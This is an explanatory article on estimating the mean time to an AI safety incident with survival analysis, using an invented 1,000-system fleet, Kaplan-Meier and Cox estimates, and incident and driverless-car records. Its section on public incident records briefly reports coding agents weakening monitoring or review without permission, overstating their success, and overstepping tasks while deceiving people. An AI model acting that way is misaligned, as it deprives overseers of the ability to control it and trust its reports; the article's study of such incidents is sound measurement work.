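# Estimating the mean time to an AI safety incident when most systems have not yet had one

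## Incident times, censoring and the mean

The mean time to an incident is the average time a system runs before something first goes wrong. Engineers use the same kind of average for machine parts. For a deployed AI system, an incident might be a leak of private data, a harmful answer that reaches a customer, or an action that nobody authorised. The operator has to define an incident before counting any.

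The mean time to an incident is hard to estimate for AI systems because the records stop too early. Suppose a manager or an insurer asks for this mean, but the operator's log covers only one year and nine in ten systems have had no incident by the end of it. For each of those systems, the log gives only a lower limit on the incident time. It might show that one system had no incident in its first four months and another had none in its first twelve. Can anyone estimate a mean from such a log, and how far should the manager trust it?

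Data of this kind already appear in AI research. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents built on language models a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Agents took the early reward in 14,025 of 84,540 runs. The other runs, more than four in five, reached step 20 without the agent taking it, so nobody knows at which step it would have done so in a longer game. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) list time to failure as a basic kind of AI reliability data, but add that an error rate may be more meaningful for a chatbot judged on the accuracy of its answers.

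The statistical methods come from medicine and engineering reliability. *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* (Stalpers and Kaplan, 2018) recounts that Paul Meier came to the problem in 1952 through an old study of cancer survival. The mathematician Edward Kaplan came to it a year later at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he wanted to know how long vacuum tubes would last in undersea telephone cables. A journal persuaded them to merge their manuscripts, and the result, Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, appeared in 1958. The subject still goes by several names, including survival analysis, reliability and event history analysis (Prinja, Gupta and Verma, *Censoring in Clinical Trials*, 2010).

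### An example fleet

An invented fleet of 1,000 AI systems will serve as the worked example throughout. Months count from each system's own launch, not from January.

| Month | What happened | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Incident | 40 |
| 4 | Observation ended, no incident so far | 200 |
| 6 | Incident | 19 |
| 8 | Observation ended, no incident so far | 301 |
| 10 | Incident | 22 |
| 12 | Observation ended, no incident so far | 418 |

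That makes 81 systems with an incident and 919 without. The 919 are *right-censored*, meaning that observation of each one ended before any incident, so its incident time is longer than the time observed by an unknown amount. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists the ways this happens to patients, and each has a counterpart here. The study may close, as happens here when the log ends. The doctors may lose touch with the patient, as happens here when an operator stops sending records. A different event may also make further observation impossible, as happens here when an operator retires a system.

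Let T be a system's incident time and C the time at which observation of it would stop. The log records the smaller of T and C, and which of them came first. A system's *follow-up* is the time it was under observation, and the *exposure* is the total follow-up across the fleet.

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a system has had no incident by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard* is the rate of incidents at time t among systems that have not yet had one. Before month 6, 40 of the original 1,000 systems had an incident and another 200 left the log. Of the remaining 760, 19 had an incident at month 6, so the hazard was 2.5%. Dividing the 19 by 1,000 would include 240 systems that could no longer add a first incident to the log.

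If you know the hazard at every time, you can calculate the survival function. *Playtime Measurement with Survival Analysis* (Viljanen, Airola and colleagues, 2017) shows this for people who give up a video game. Of 1,000 imagined players, half quit after the first session, a fifth of the remainder after the second, and a fifth of those still left after the third. The share who play on is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, or 320 players. When time is continuous, the hazard h(t) is a rate per unit of time, not a probability, so it can be larger than 1. For a system with no incident so far, the chance of one in a short interval Δt is about h(t) × Δt, and the product of shares becomes S(t) = exp(−∫ h(u) du), with the integral running from 0 to t.

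### The mean as an area

In an example separate from the fleet, someone watches five systems until every one has had an incident, after 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 months. We can draw each system as a horizontal bar with one square block for each month it ran, then stack the bars with their left ends aligned and the longest at the bottom. The drawing has 15 blocks for 5 systems, so the mean is 15/5 = 3 months.

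Now count the same blocks by column. The column for the first month is five blocks high, since all five systems ran through it. The next columns are four, two, two, one and one blocks high, and the total is of course still 15. Divide each height by five and the columns become 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Those are the shares of systems still free of incidents as each month begins, in other words the survival function. The right-hand edge of the stack is the survival curve, a staircase coming down, and the area under it is the mean:

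mean = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

*Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same argument in algebra. It writes a lifetime of k steps as a sum of k ones, then changes the order in which the ones are added. The textbook *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) prints the terms in staggered rows that look much like the bars. For continuous time, Kaplan and Meier mention that integration by parts proves the result.

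One of the five systems in the drawing lasted six months and alone supplies 6 of the 15 blocks. A long, thin strip under the end of the curve can thus hold a large part of the area, and in a young fleet nobody has observed that part yet. If some systems would never have an incident, the curve levels off above zero, and the area under it, and therefore the mean, is infinite.

### Two wrong answers

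Someone in a hurry will probably try one of two shortcuts on the fleet's log. One is to average the incident times that the log contains and leave out everything else:

(40 × 3 + 19 × 6 + 22 × 10) / 81 = 454 / 81 = 5.6 months.

The other keeps all 1,000 systems but treats each censored one as if it had failed on its last day of observation:

(454 + 200 × 4 + 301 × 8 + 418 × 12) / 1,000 = 8,678 / 1,000 = 8.7 months.

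(The 8,678 is the fleet's exposure, in system-months.)

Both answers are too low. The 8.7-month calculation uses a time shorter than the true one for every censored system and a longer one for none, so the average of the fleet's 1,000 true incident times must be above 8.7 months. The incidents-only figure of 5.6 months is even lower, so it cannot be the fleet's average under any assumption about the future.

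The average of 5.6 mostly reflects fast failures, because the log is more likely to include early incidents than late ones. All 1,000 systems were under observation at month 3, so an incident due then was sure to appear in the log. An incident due at month 10 went unseen in the 501 systems whose observation had ended at month 4 or month 8, and one due at month 13 went unseen in all 1,000.

A widely shared graph from 2015 had the same fault. It seemed to show that rap and hip-hop musicians die at about 30, half the age at which musicians in most other genres die. Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality* explains that the genre was less than 40 years old and most of its stars were still alive, so the average could include only early deaths. Dianna Kenny, the researcher behind the graph, had explained this in the accompanying article, but people shared the graph without it.

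Dropping censored cases can distort an estimate more than it does for the fleet. Kaplan and Meier imagine a batch of 100 items tested for two years, of which 30 outlast the first year and 15 outlast the second. A later batch of 1,000 is tested for only one year, and 250 are still working at the end. If those 250 are left out, the estimated share of items lasting two years is 15 in 850, or 1.8%, whereas Kaplan and Meier's method gives 12.7%.

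The stack of bars also shows where the 8.7 months comes from. When the fleet's 1,000 *logged* times are drawn that way, the column heights drop at month 3, when 40 systems have an incident, and again at month 4, from 960 to 760, when 200 systems leave the log and none has an incident. The area under this staircase is 8.7 months, but its height is the share of systems still in the log, and the mean requires the share still free of incidents. Bouaziz gives a formula for the gap in *The effect of ignoring censoring in survival analysis*. If observation ends for reasons unconnected with the incidents, the staircase from the logged times estimates S(t) × P(C > t), the survival function multiplied by the chance that observation is still going on. This product is never above S(t), and it falls to zero by month 12.

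Bouaziz also measured the errors by simulation, where the true mean is known. In one set-up the true times were spread evenly from 0 to 10, with a mean of 5, and half of them were censored. Over 50,000 simulated data sets, the incidents-only average was 2.2 too low, and the average that counts the last day as a failure was 1.4 too low. Another set-up used a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes, with a true mean of about 4.43 and again half the times censored. This time the incidents-only average was closer, at 0.8 too low, while the other was 1.5 too low, so neither shortcut is reliably better. Even with only a tenth of the times censored, both averages were still 0.1 to 0.3 too low in both set-ups.

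The opposite mistake is to count every censored system as incident-free, which makes systems look safer than they are. The fleet's operator would make this mistake by announcing that 92% of its systems went a year without an incident. Only 418 systems reached month 12 under observation, and the 92% also includes 501 systems that were censored earlier and might have had an incident by then. The surgeon William Halsted reported on 50 breast cancer patients in 1894, when 19 had died, which gives a crude survival rate of 62%. Many of the survivors had only recently had their operation. Stalpers and Kaplan re-analysed his cases, allowing for the short follow-up, and found that 41% lived for more than three years.

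### Why a larger fleet does not help

Watching more systems for the same length of time does not correct the average. With 10,000 systems and the same pattern, the log would hold 810 incidents and 9,190 censored systems, and the shortcuts would still give 5.6 and 8.7 months. A larger sample reduces the scatter that comes from chance, but this error comes from when observation stopped. Bouaziz tried different sample sizes and found the same bias in each. If anything, a larger fleet is more dangerous, because it gives the wrong number a narrow margin of error.

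The shortfall shrinks with longer follow-up and grows when events are rare, according to *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026), which derives the bias of estimates that treat every logged time as a true event time. A one-year log of systems that rarely fail has both short follow-up and rare events.

### What the log cannot reach

The Kaplan-Meier estimator can correct part of the error. It is a step-shaped estimate of S(t) that assumes no particular distribution and accounts for systems that leave the log early. In Bouaziz's simulations, the area under it up to a fixed time was almost exactly right, while both shortcuts were still too low over the same period.

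The area under S(t) from zero to a horizon τ is called the *restricted mean*. It is the average incident-free time within that period, or equivalently the mean of the smaller of T and τ. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* describes it, for a medical trial, as the average number of days alive within the first τ days after treatment begins. With a horizon of 12 months, a system that fails at month 3 counts as 3, and one that would run for ten years counts as 12. The restricted mean depends a good deal on the choice of horizon, but a horizon within the observation period limits the calculation to times that the data cover.

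The full mean has no such protection. Liu and Li (2021), in *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest*, split it in two at the last moment when anyone could have observed an event. For the fleet that moment is month 12:

mean = (average T among systems that fail by month 12) × (their share) + (average T among systems that fail later) × (their share).

A log that ends at month 12 records no later failures, so it provides no data for estimating their average time, however carefully the first 12 months are analyzed. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* states that the full mean can be estimated without extrapolation only if the survival curve reaches zero during observation. The fleet is far from meeting this condition, since 418 systems still had not had an incident at month 12.

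Kaplan and Meier wrote in 1958 that "there is no satisfactory way to estimate" the mean when much of the survival curve is likely to go unobserved. They passed on an earlier statistician's suggestion to report a "mean life limited to a time L" instead, which is now called the restricted mean. The insurer's question is about the full mean, though, and *Stable Survival Extrapolation via Transfer Learning* (2024) warns that the area under the curve up to the end of follow-up can be very far from the full mean when follow-up is short or deaths are few. Estimating the full mean therefore requires assuming a shape for the tail, the part of the survival curve beyond the data.

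## Turning deployment logs into survival data

A deployment log is usually a long list of dated events, such as a system going live, a monitor raising an alert or a contract ending. The Kaplan-Meier method needs a shorter table, with one row per system showing how long it was observed and whether an incident ended the observation. The example fleet came with this table, but a real operator has to build it, and must first decide what counts as a system, how to measure its time, what counts as an incident and when observation stops. Operators who decide these differently can get very different means from the same log.

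### Unit, clock, incident and end of observation

Each row of the table is one unit, which could be a model version, a customer's deployment or a single agent session. An insurer who covers customers will want deployments, and the fleet's 1,000 systems are best read as deployments too. Model versions suit a developer deciding whether to release the next one, but the table will have few rows.

Sessions are plentiful and brief. In the marshmallow experiment of Bogdanov and colleagues, the unit was one run, and time was measured in its 20 steps. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used conversations that each began with a question the model had answered correctly. Up to eight hostile follow-ups challenged that answer, and the event was the first time the model changed it. Such data show how risk changes within a session, but don't give a time in months for a deployment that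 runs thousands of sessions.

Survival time should be measured in opportunities to fail. A deployment that handles a million requests a month has ten thousand times as many opportunities for an incident as one that handles a hundred, yet both age by a month every month. Counting requests makes the two comparable. For agents on long tasks, counting steps may be better still, and for jailbreaks the natural measure is the attacker's effort. Calendar time is also worth keeping, because insurers sell cover by the year. Counting requests can cause a problem when the log closes on one date. Busy systems are then cut off at higher counts than quiet ones, so if they are also riskier per request, the cut-off depends on risk.

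Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that official definitions of an incident differ. The OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has happened. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, also includes near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt.

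The severity threshold can greatly change the estimated mean time to an incident. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports these crash rates per million miles up to June 2026: 0.67 for crashes with any reported injury, 0.29 for those in which an airbag opened, and 0.01 for those with a serious injury or death. A low threshold gives more events and a steadier estimate, but that estimate is of the time to a minor incident. The operator should fix the threshold before looking at the log, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick one that gives the mean they want.

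*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that makes most of these choices explicit by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. For the fleet, the question might be how many customer deployments in their first year of use had a first leak of private data each month.

Observation ends at the first incident, or when the operator can no longer detect one, and the table should record the reason. In the two experiments above, the researchers fixed the end in advance, at step 20 and turn 8, so a run that had not failed by then stopped regardless of how it was going. Deployments rarely end at a point fixed in advance.

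### Three rows

Here are three of the fleet's deployments after those decisions.

| System | Live from | Model version | Observed from month | Observed to month | Incident | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Leak of private data |
| B | 3 March 2025 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | Customer withdrew it |
| C | 1 April 2025 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | Log closed |

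System A leaked data on 3 May, so its row has a 1, and three months is its actual time to incident. B's customer switched it off on 3 November, so its row has a 0, which marks it as right-censored at eight months. C was still running without an incident when its log closed after a year.

If nothing has gone wrong with the data, the estimator needs only the "observed to" and "incident" columns. It multiplies the shares of systems that got past each month with incidents, which for the whole fleet gives

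S(12) = 960/1,000 × 741/760 × 418/440 = 0.889.

So an estimated 11.1% of systems have an incident within a year. The other columns are there because things do go wrong.

### Missing and late incidents

When nobody notices an incident, the log records a 0 where there should be a 1 and overstates the system's incident-free time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. A log fed only by the monitors would have missed those, and the figure leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors caught. A jump in the recorded incident rate just after the operator installs a better monitor is one warning sign that earlier incidents were missed. Reviewers can estimate how many were missed by reading a random sample of the histories recorded as incident-free, provided they can recognise an incident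 in them.

Late reports distort the end of the survival curve. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AIID. Suppose half of the fleet's 22 incidents at month 10 were still unreported when the operator extracted the log. The hazard that month would appear to be 11/440, or 2.5%, instead of 5%, and the estimate of S(12) would be 0.913.

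Because incidents are reported late, the latest months always look the safest, then look worse when someone extracts the same log again later. The simplest fix is to end follow-up some months before the extraction date, which shortens the curve. Abraham and colleagues instead estimate the pattern of delays and scale up the recent counts, which assumes that reports will keep arriving about as slowly as before. Both methods require each row to include the date when the incident began. The European Commission's reporting template has separate entries for the start, end and detection of an incident, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally define them.

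### Late arrivals, updates and repeats

*Delayed entry* means that observation begins after a system has already run for some time without an incident. Suppose the operator adds 500 older deployments to the fleet, each of which had run for five months before anyone logged it. Any deployments launched at the same time that failed in those five months are missing from the log. If the 500 count as under observation from launch, the hazard at month 3 appears to be 40/1,500, or 2.7%, when it was 4%. Entering 5 in their "observed from" column corrects this, because they then count only from month 6 onward. The correction assumes that a system's later risk doesn't depend on when it entered the log. If none of the oldest systems in a table failed early, there is good reason to suspect delayed entry.

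Li and colleagues' data passed through a similar filter, since they include only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Their curves therefore describe how long a model keeps to a correct answer, but don't measure how often it starts with one.

If the supplier replaces the model behind system C in month 7, the log can keep one row for the system or split it in two. Keeping one row gives the mean for a deployment with its updates included, which is probably what an insurer wants. A developer comparing versions would close the row at month 7 with a 0 and open another for the new version. The new row starts at month 0 if the update resets the risk. If the deployment's age still matters, perhaps because users have connected more tools to it over time, the new row starts at month 7, as delayed entry. A drawback of splitting the row is that suppliers may well rush out an update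 after a near miss, which ends observation of the old version just as it starts to look dangerous. Operators can look for sudden steps in the hazard on release dates, but this check can't detect a change in the hazard that an update causes after the log ends.

The mean time to an incident depends only on the *first* incident in each system. If every incident gets its own row, a deployment with five incidents counts five times. An insurer that pays for each claim can count later incidents separately, as the average number of incidents per system by month t. Before counting incidents, analysts have to decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or several, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, partly solves this in the data from its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. One identifier links reports of the same crash and another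 links crashes of the same vehicle, so analysts can usually tell a duplicate report from a repeat crash.

### One flaw in many systems

Hundreds of AI deployments may run on one model, and a flaw in that model, or one published attack, can hit them all in the same week. Their failures are therefore often not independent, although the usual margin of error for a survival curve assumes they are.

Flaws shared by several deployments are hard to see when we measure time from each system's launch. Incidents that one flaw causes in the same week of October can fall in month 3 for one deployment and month 10 for another, so they scatter along the curve. The table keeps calendar date and model version because the incidents appear together only when sorted by both.

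The estimate itself may still be about right on average, but it is far less certain than 1,000 rows suggest. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size for n systems in groups of m:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between incidents in the same group. Suppose the fleet runs on 20 model versions with 50 deployments each, and ρ is only 0.1. The effective sample is then 1,000/5.9, or about 169 systems. The 95% margin around the 4% that failed at month 3 widens from 2.8–5.2% to 1.0–7.0%.

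To allow for this, the operator can compute the margin by resampling whole model versions instead of single deployments. This assumes that the versions fail independently and that there are a fair number of them. The method doesn't work if the whole fleet runs on one model, and the log may show no correlation until the shared flaw is discovered.

The average failure rate also does not reveal links between agents' failures. Bogdanov and colleagues let some agents see what other agents were doing. Of the agents in this group that took the early reward, 5.0% gave their peers' behaviour as the reason. None of the isolated agents did, yet the two groups failed at almost the same rate.

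### Systems that leave because they are at risk

At month 10, the fleet had 440 systems under observation, and 22 of them had an incident. The Kaplan-Meier estimator applies that 5% to every system that would have reached month 10 without an incident, including those that had already left observation. Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025) write in *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* that those censored at a given time must be "representative of all subjects who remain at risk". If they are not, the censoring is *informative*, meaning it is related to how soon the system would have had an incident.

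System B shows the danger. Its customer withdrew it at month 8, as happened with 300 others. Perhaps the contracts simply ran out. But suppose that in 30 of the 301 cases an engineer had seen trouble coming and switched the system off just before an incident. Had those 30 stayed on, month 8 would have had 30 incidents among 741 systems, and

S(12) = 960/1,000 × 741/760 × 711/741 × 418/440 = 0.853.

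The chance of an incident within a year rises from 11.1% to 14.7%, or by about a third, because of 3% of the fleet. The error can also go the other way if customers mostly drop systems they hardly use, because the safe ones then leave the data early and the curve shows too high a risk.

The times and the 0s and 1s are identical in all these cases, so no test on those two columns can distinguish them. That requires other evidence, such as the recorded reasons for leaving, or a comparison of earlier alerts in the systems that left and those that stayed.

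One remedy is to treat withdrawal as a *competing event*, an outcome that makes a later incident impossible, and to estimate the share of systems that have an incident before they are withdrawn. If all 301 departures at month 8 were withdrawals, 4% of the fleet has an incident at month 3, another 2.4% at month 6 and 2.8% at month 10, for a first-year total of 9.2%. This estimate requires no assumptions about what the withdrawn systems would have done. However, it reflects the operator's current withdrawal practices and would be too low for a customer who never withdraws a system.

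Another remedy is *weighting by the probability of censoring*, which counts the systems that stayed more heavily to represent similar ones that left. If 141 of the 741 systems at month 8 had set off an alert, suppose 101 of these left and 40 stayed. Of the 600 without an alert, 200 left and 400 stayed. At month 10 there were incidents in 10 of the 40 and in 12 of the 400. Each of the 40 counts as 141/40, or about 3.5 systems, and each of the 400 counts as 600/400, or 1.5. The weighted hazard is 7.2% instead of 5%, and S(12) falls to 0.869.

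Weighting works only if leaving was unrelated to risk among systems with the same alert history, and if some systems with each history stayed. If all 141 systems with an alert had left, none would remain to be weighted. Voinot and colleagues describe an alternative that models incident times from the systems' characteristics, without modelling which systems leave. Both approaches did well in their simulations of randomised trials. They also found that estimators with an assumed formula did best when the formula was right, while those without one needed large samples.

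*Worst-case bounds* make no assumption about why systems left. S(12) is 0.418 if all 501 systems that left at months 4 and 8 had an incident straight afterwards, and 0.919 if none of them had one before month 12. That range is too wide to be much use, but it narrows to between 0.853 and 0.892 if the operator can show that only the 30 doubtful withdrawals were related to risk. For an operator with good records of why systems left, this narrower calculation seems the best option, because it is easy to explain and the insurer can challenge the figure of 30 directly.

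### What public incident records contain

An outsider trying to fill in such a table for real AI systems would mostly find the rows with a 1. The best-known collections are the AIID, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. They hold only what someone has published or volunteered, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. Seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The data fields that paper lists include the date, the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, but none measures how much anyone used the system.

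*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Without usage figures, we can't tell whether OpenAI's systems are riskier or more widely used, and press coverage favours large, English-speaking companies, according to the study. Averaging the times from launch to incident in such a database would repeat the mistake behind the fleet's 5.6-month figure, because the average would leave out systems that have had no incident, and here we wouldn't even know how many of those there are.

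Raw counts can also mislead about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated exposure from other sources. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with user numbers and market shares to estimate that such conversations in the United States grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate relies heavily on applying ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and they give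 only 58.6% probability to their own conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly concludes that usage of frontier AI as a whole is growing much faster than incidents, based on three yearly data points and an index that mixes near misses with actual harm.

An incident record without exposure data can give a minimum number of incidents and some idea of what kinds occur. If usage figures are available from another source and reporting habits hold steady, it can also suggest whether the rate is rising or falling. It isn't enough to estimate a hazard, a survival curve or a mean time to incident.

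A few records of AI agents include exposure, such as the number of sessions observed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions had a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% had a severe case of it overstating its success. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 runs set off a moderate alert, fewer than one in 10,000, and none reached the highest severity level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. The rates in the two projects probably differ largely because of where each set its threshold. Both projects report a share of sessions and do not follow any one deployment over months. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more typical record. It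 lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, but does not count the sessions they came from.

### Driverless cars as a comparison

Incident reporting for driverless cars is years ahead of reporting for other AI systems, but it still has gaps. Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Makers of cars with only driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, so a company whose cars send back more crash data can look more dangerous than its rivals.

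Even the crash counts need cleaning. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) told the regulator that it had to exclude 25% of the unique records in one study because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. Of the remaining records, 78% described crashes milder than those people normally report to the police, which leaves about one in six of the original records. The institute asked for compulsory monthly mileage figures.

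California already requires companies testing driverless cars to report both collisions and mileage, and Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to check the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database had between 0 and 4 driverless-car incidents a month from 2019 to early 2025, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one of them to allow for late reports barely helped.

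California's older measure counts disengagements, when the software stops driving during a test. This measure is probably also subject to informative censoring. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does not require disengagement reports for cars running under a deployment permit, so a company drops out of the record when it moves from testing to deployment, and the companies that get that far are presumably the safer ones. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* against using the reports to rank companies at all, since each company picks its own routes and conditions. The DMV's replacement rules, set out in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, cover system failures, stranded vehicles and miles travelled.

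Waymo's figures are the most complete of these. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver and list each crash with its NHTSA report number. Outsiders can therefore check the crash count, but they have to take the mileage on trust. Lin and colleagues observe that the operator commonly has both the best data and an interest in the result. Waymo computes its margins of error with a method that treats crashes as independent, although the cars share one driving system.

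Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or an average of one every 1.5 million miles. Fleet totals are enough to calculate this rate, but they can't show whether the hazard rises or falls as a vehicle gets older. To show that, Waymo would have to publish the mileage of each car, including the cars that have never crashed.

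## Estimating the survival curve and finding where it stops

With one row of data per system, an operator can estimate a survival curve, which falls in steps. For most AI fleets the curve will stop well above zero, and the estimate of the mean then depends heavily on how the analyst treats the time after that.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Let d be the number of systems that have an incident at a given time, and r the number *at risk*, meaning under observation and free of incidents just before that time. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is

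S(t) = the product of (1 − d/r) over all incident times up to t.

| Month | At risk (r) | Incidents (d) | 1 − d/r | S(t) from this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 6 | 760 | 19 | 0.975 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 440 | 22 | 0.950 | 0.8892 |

The curve is flat between these months and stays at 0.8892 until month 12. The departures at months 4 and 8 do not lower it, but they reduce r for later incidents. If an incident and a departure have the same date, Kaplan and Meier count the incident first, so a system that leaves in month 10 is still at risk for that month's incidents. An operator who logs by the month needs this rule because incidents and departures will often share a date.

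*The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data* (Efron, 1967) gives an equivalent procedure. Every system starts with a weight of 1. When a system leaves without an incident, we divide its weight equally among the systems still under observation. At month 4, 200 systems leave, and each of the 760 that remain now counts as 1.26 systems. The 19 incidents at month 6 therefore count as 24. After the departures at month 8, each of the remaining 440 counts as 2.13 systems, so the 22 incidents at month 10 count as 46.8. The weighted incidents add up to 40 + 24 + 46.8 = 110.8 out of 1,000, or 11.1%, the same as before.

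Observation of the last 418 systems ends at month 12. Their combined weight is 889, and it cannot be passed on because no system was observed for longer. The data provide no basis for assigning it to any particular later date.

The heavier weights also make the late part of the curve less certain. The usual margin of error comes from Greenwood's formula, which the encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* gives as

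variance of S(t) = S(t)² × the sum of d / (r(r − d)) over all incident times up to t.

For the fleet at month 12, the standard error is 0.012 and the 95% interval runs from 0.865 to 0.914. Month 10 has 27% of the incidents but contributes 61% of the sum. The formula assumes that systems fail independently, so a flaw shared by many deployments would widen the interval, as it did in the example of the 20 model versions.

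### The Cox model and the Breslow curve

The Kaplan-Meier estimator treats all systems at risk as alike. An operator may know that some are more dangerous, perhaps because they can send emails and run code while others only answer questions. The *Cox model* allows for this by multiplying a common baseline hazard by a factor for each system:

h(t) for a system with characteristic z = h₀(t) × exp(βz).

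Here z might be 1 for a system that can act and 0 for one that only answers. The regression estimates β by comparing the systems that have an incident with all those at risk at the same time, without assuming any shape for the baseline hazard h₀(t). The *Breslow estimator* then supplies the baseline survival curve:

S₀(t) = exp(−the sum of d/R over all incident times up to t),

where R is the sum of exp(βz) over every system still under observation at that incident time, including the ones that fail then. Systems that left earlier are not in R. The curve for any particular system is S₀(t) raised to the power exp(βz).

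Suppose half of the systems at risk at each incident date can act, and their hazard estimated from the regression is three times that of the others. At month 3, R is 500 × 1 + 500 × 3 = 2,000, so the 40 incidents add 40/2,000 = 0.02 to the sum. Month 6 adds 19/1,520 and month 10 adds 22/880, for a total of 0.0575. The chance of a year without an incident is then exp(−0.0575) = 0.944 for a system that only answers and 0.944³ = 0.842 for one that can act.

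If the model includes no characteristics, every exp(βz) equals 1 and R is just the number at risk. The sum becomes 0.04 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.115, and the Breslow estimate is exp(−0.115) = 0.891. The Kaplan-Meier figure of 0.889 is slightly lower because 1 − x is less than exp(−x) for any positive x. The gap rarely matters while many systems are at risk, but it can be large at the end of a log. If the last system under observation has an incident, the Kaplan-Meier curve falls to zero, whereas the Breslow curve falls only to 37% of its previous height and so stays above zero even if every system in the log has failed.

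Allowing for differences between systems doesn't extend the curve any further in time. Both curves in the example are powers of the same baseline, and the data on that baseline end at month 12.

### After the last incident and after the last observation

The last incident in the fleet came at month 10 and the last observation at month 12. The curve is flat between those months because none of the 418 systems under observation had an incident. This flat stretch is therefore estimated from data, like the one between months 3 and 6.

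The fleet's data end at month 12. Kaplan and Meier left the survival curve undefined past the end of the data, saying only that it lies between zero and its last value. The chance that a system in the fleet gets through two years without an incident could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.889.

Gill (1981), in *Large sample behaviour of the product-limit estimator on the whole line*, kept the curve at its last value for all later times, a convention called *carrying forward*. Efron instead set the curve to zero after the last observation, even if that observation was censored. In his weighting procedure, this puts the leftover 889 at month 12, as if all 418 systems had an incident that day.

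Some analysts end the curve even earlier, dropping it to zero immediately after the last *incident*. This is one of the options included in *Extrapolation Before Imputation Reduces Bias When Imputing Censored Covariates* (Lotspeich and Garcia, 2023). For the fleet, it would discard two months of observation in which 418 systems ran without an incident.

| Convention | What it implies for the 418 systems | Mean |
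|---|---|---|
| Zero after the last incident | All fail just after month 10 | 9.6 months |
| Zero after the last observation (Efron) | All fail at month 12 | 11.4 months |
| Carry forward (Gill) | None ever fails | Infinite |
| Undefined (Kaplan and Meier) | Nothing | No estimate |

The 11.4 months is the area of four rectangles:

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.936 + 2 × 0.8892 = 11.4.

This figure is a sound estimate of the restricted mean over 12 months but a poor estimate of the full mean, because nobody believes that nine-tenths of the fleet would fail on the day the log closed. The infinite mean is no better, because it requires that 88.9% of systems would never have an incident, which a year's log can't establish. Lotspeich and Garcia reject carrying the curve's last value forward for Huntington's disease, since everyone at risk in the study would eventually receive a diagnosis. Some AI systems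 might never fail, but nothing suggests that their share equals the height at which the curve stopped.

Efron and Gill proposed these conventions for purposes other than estimating the mean from a short log. Efron needed a complete curve for a test that compares two groups of patients. Gill was studying how the estimator behaves in large samples, and for the mean lifetime he counted the area under the curve only up to the last observation. He ended that part of the paper with the hope that his conditions "will discourage actual estimation of mean lifetime in practical applications!"

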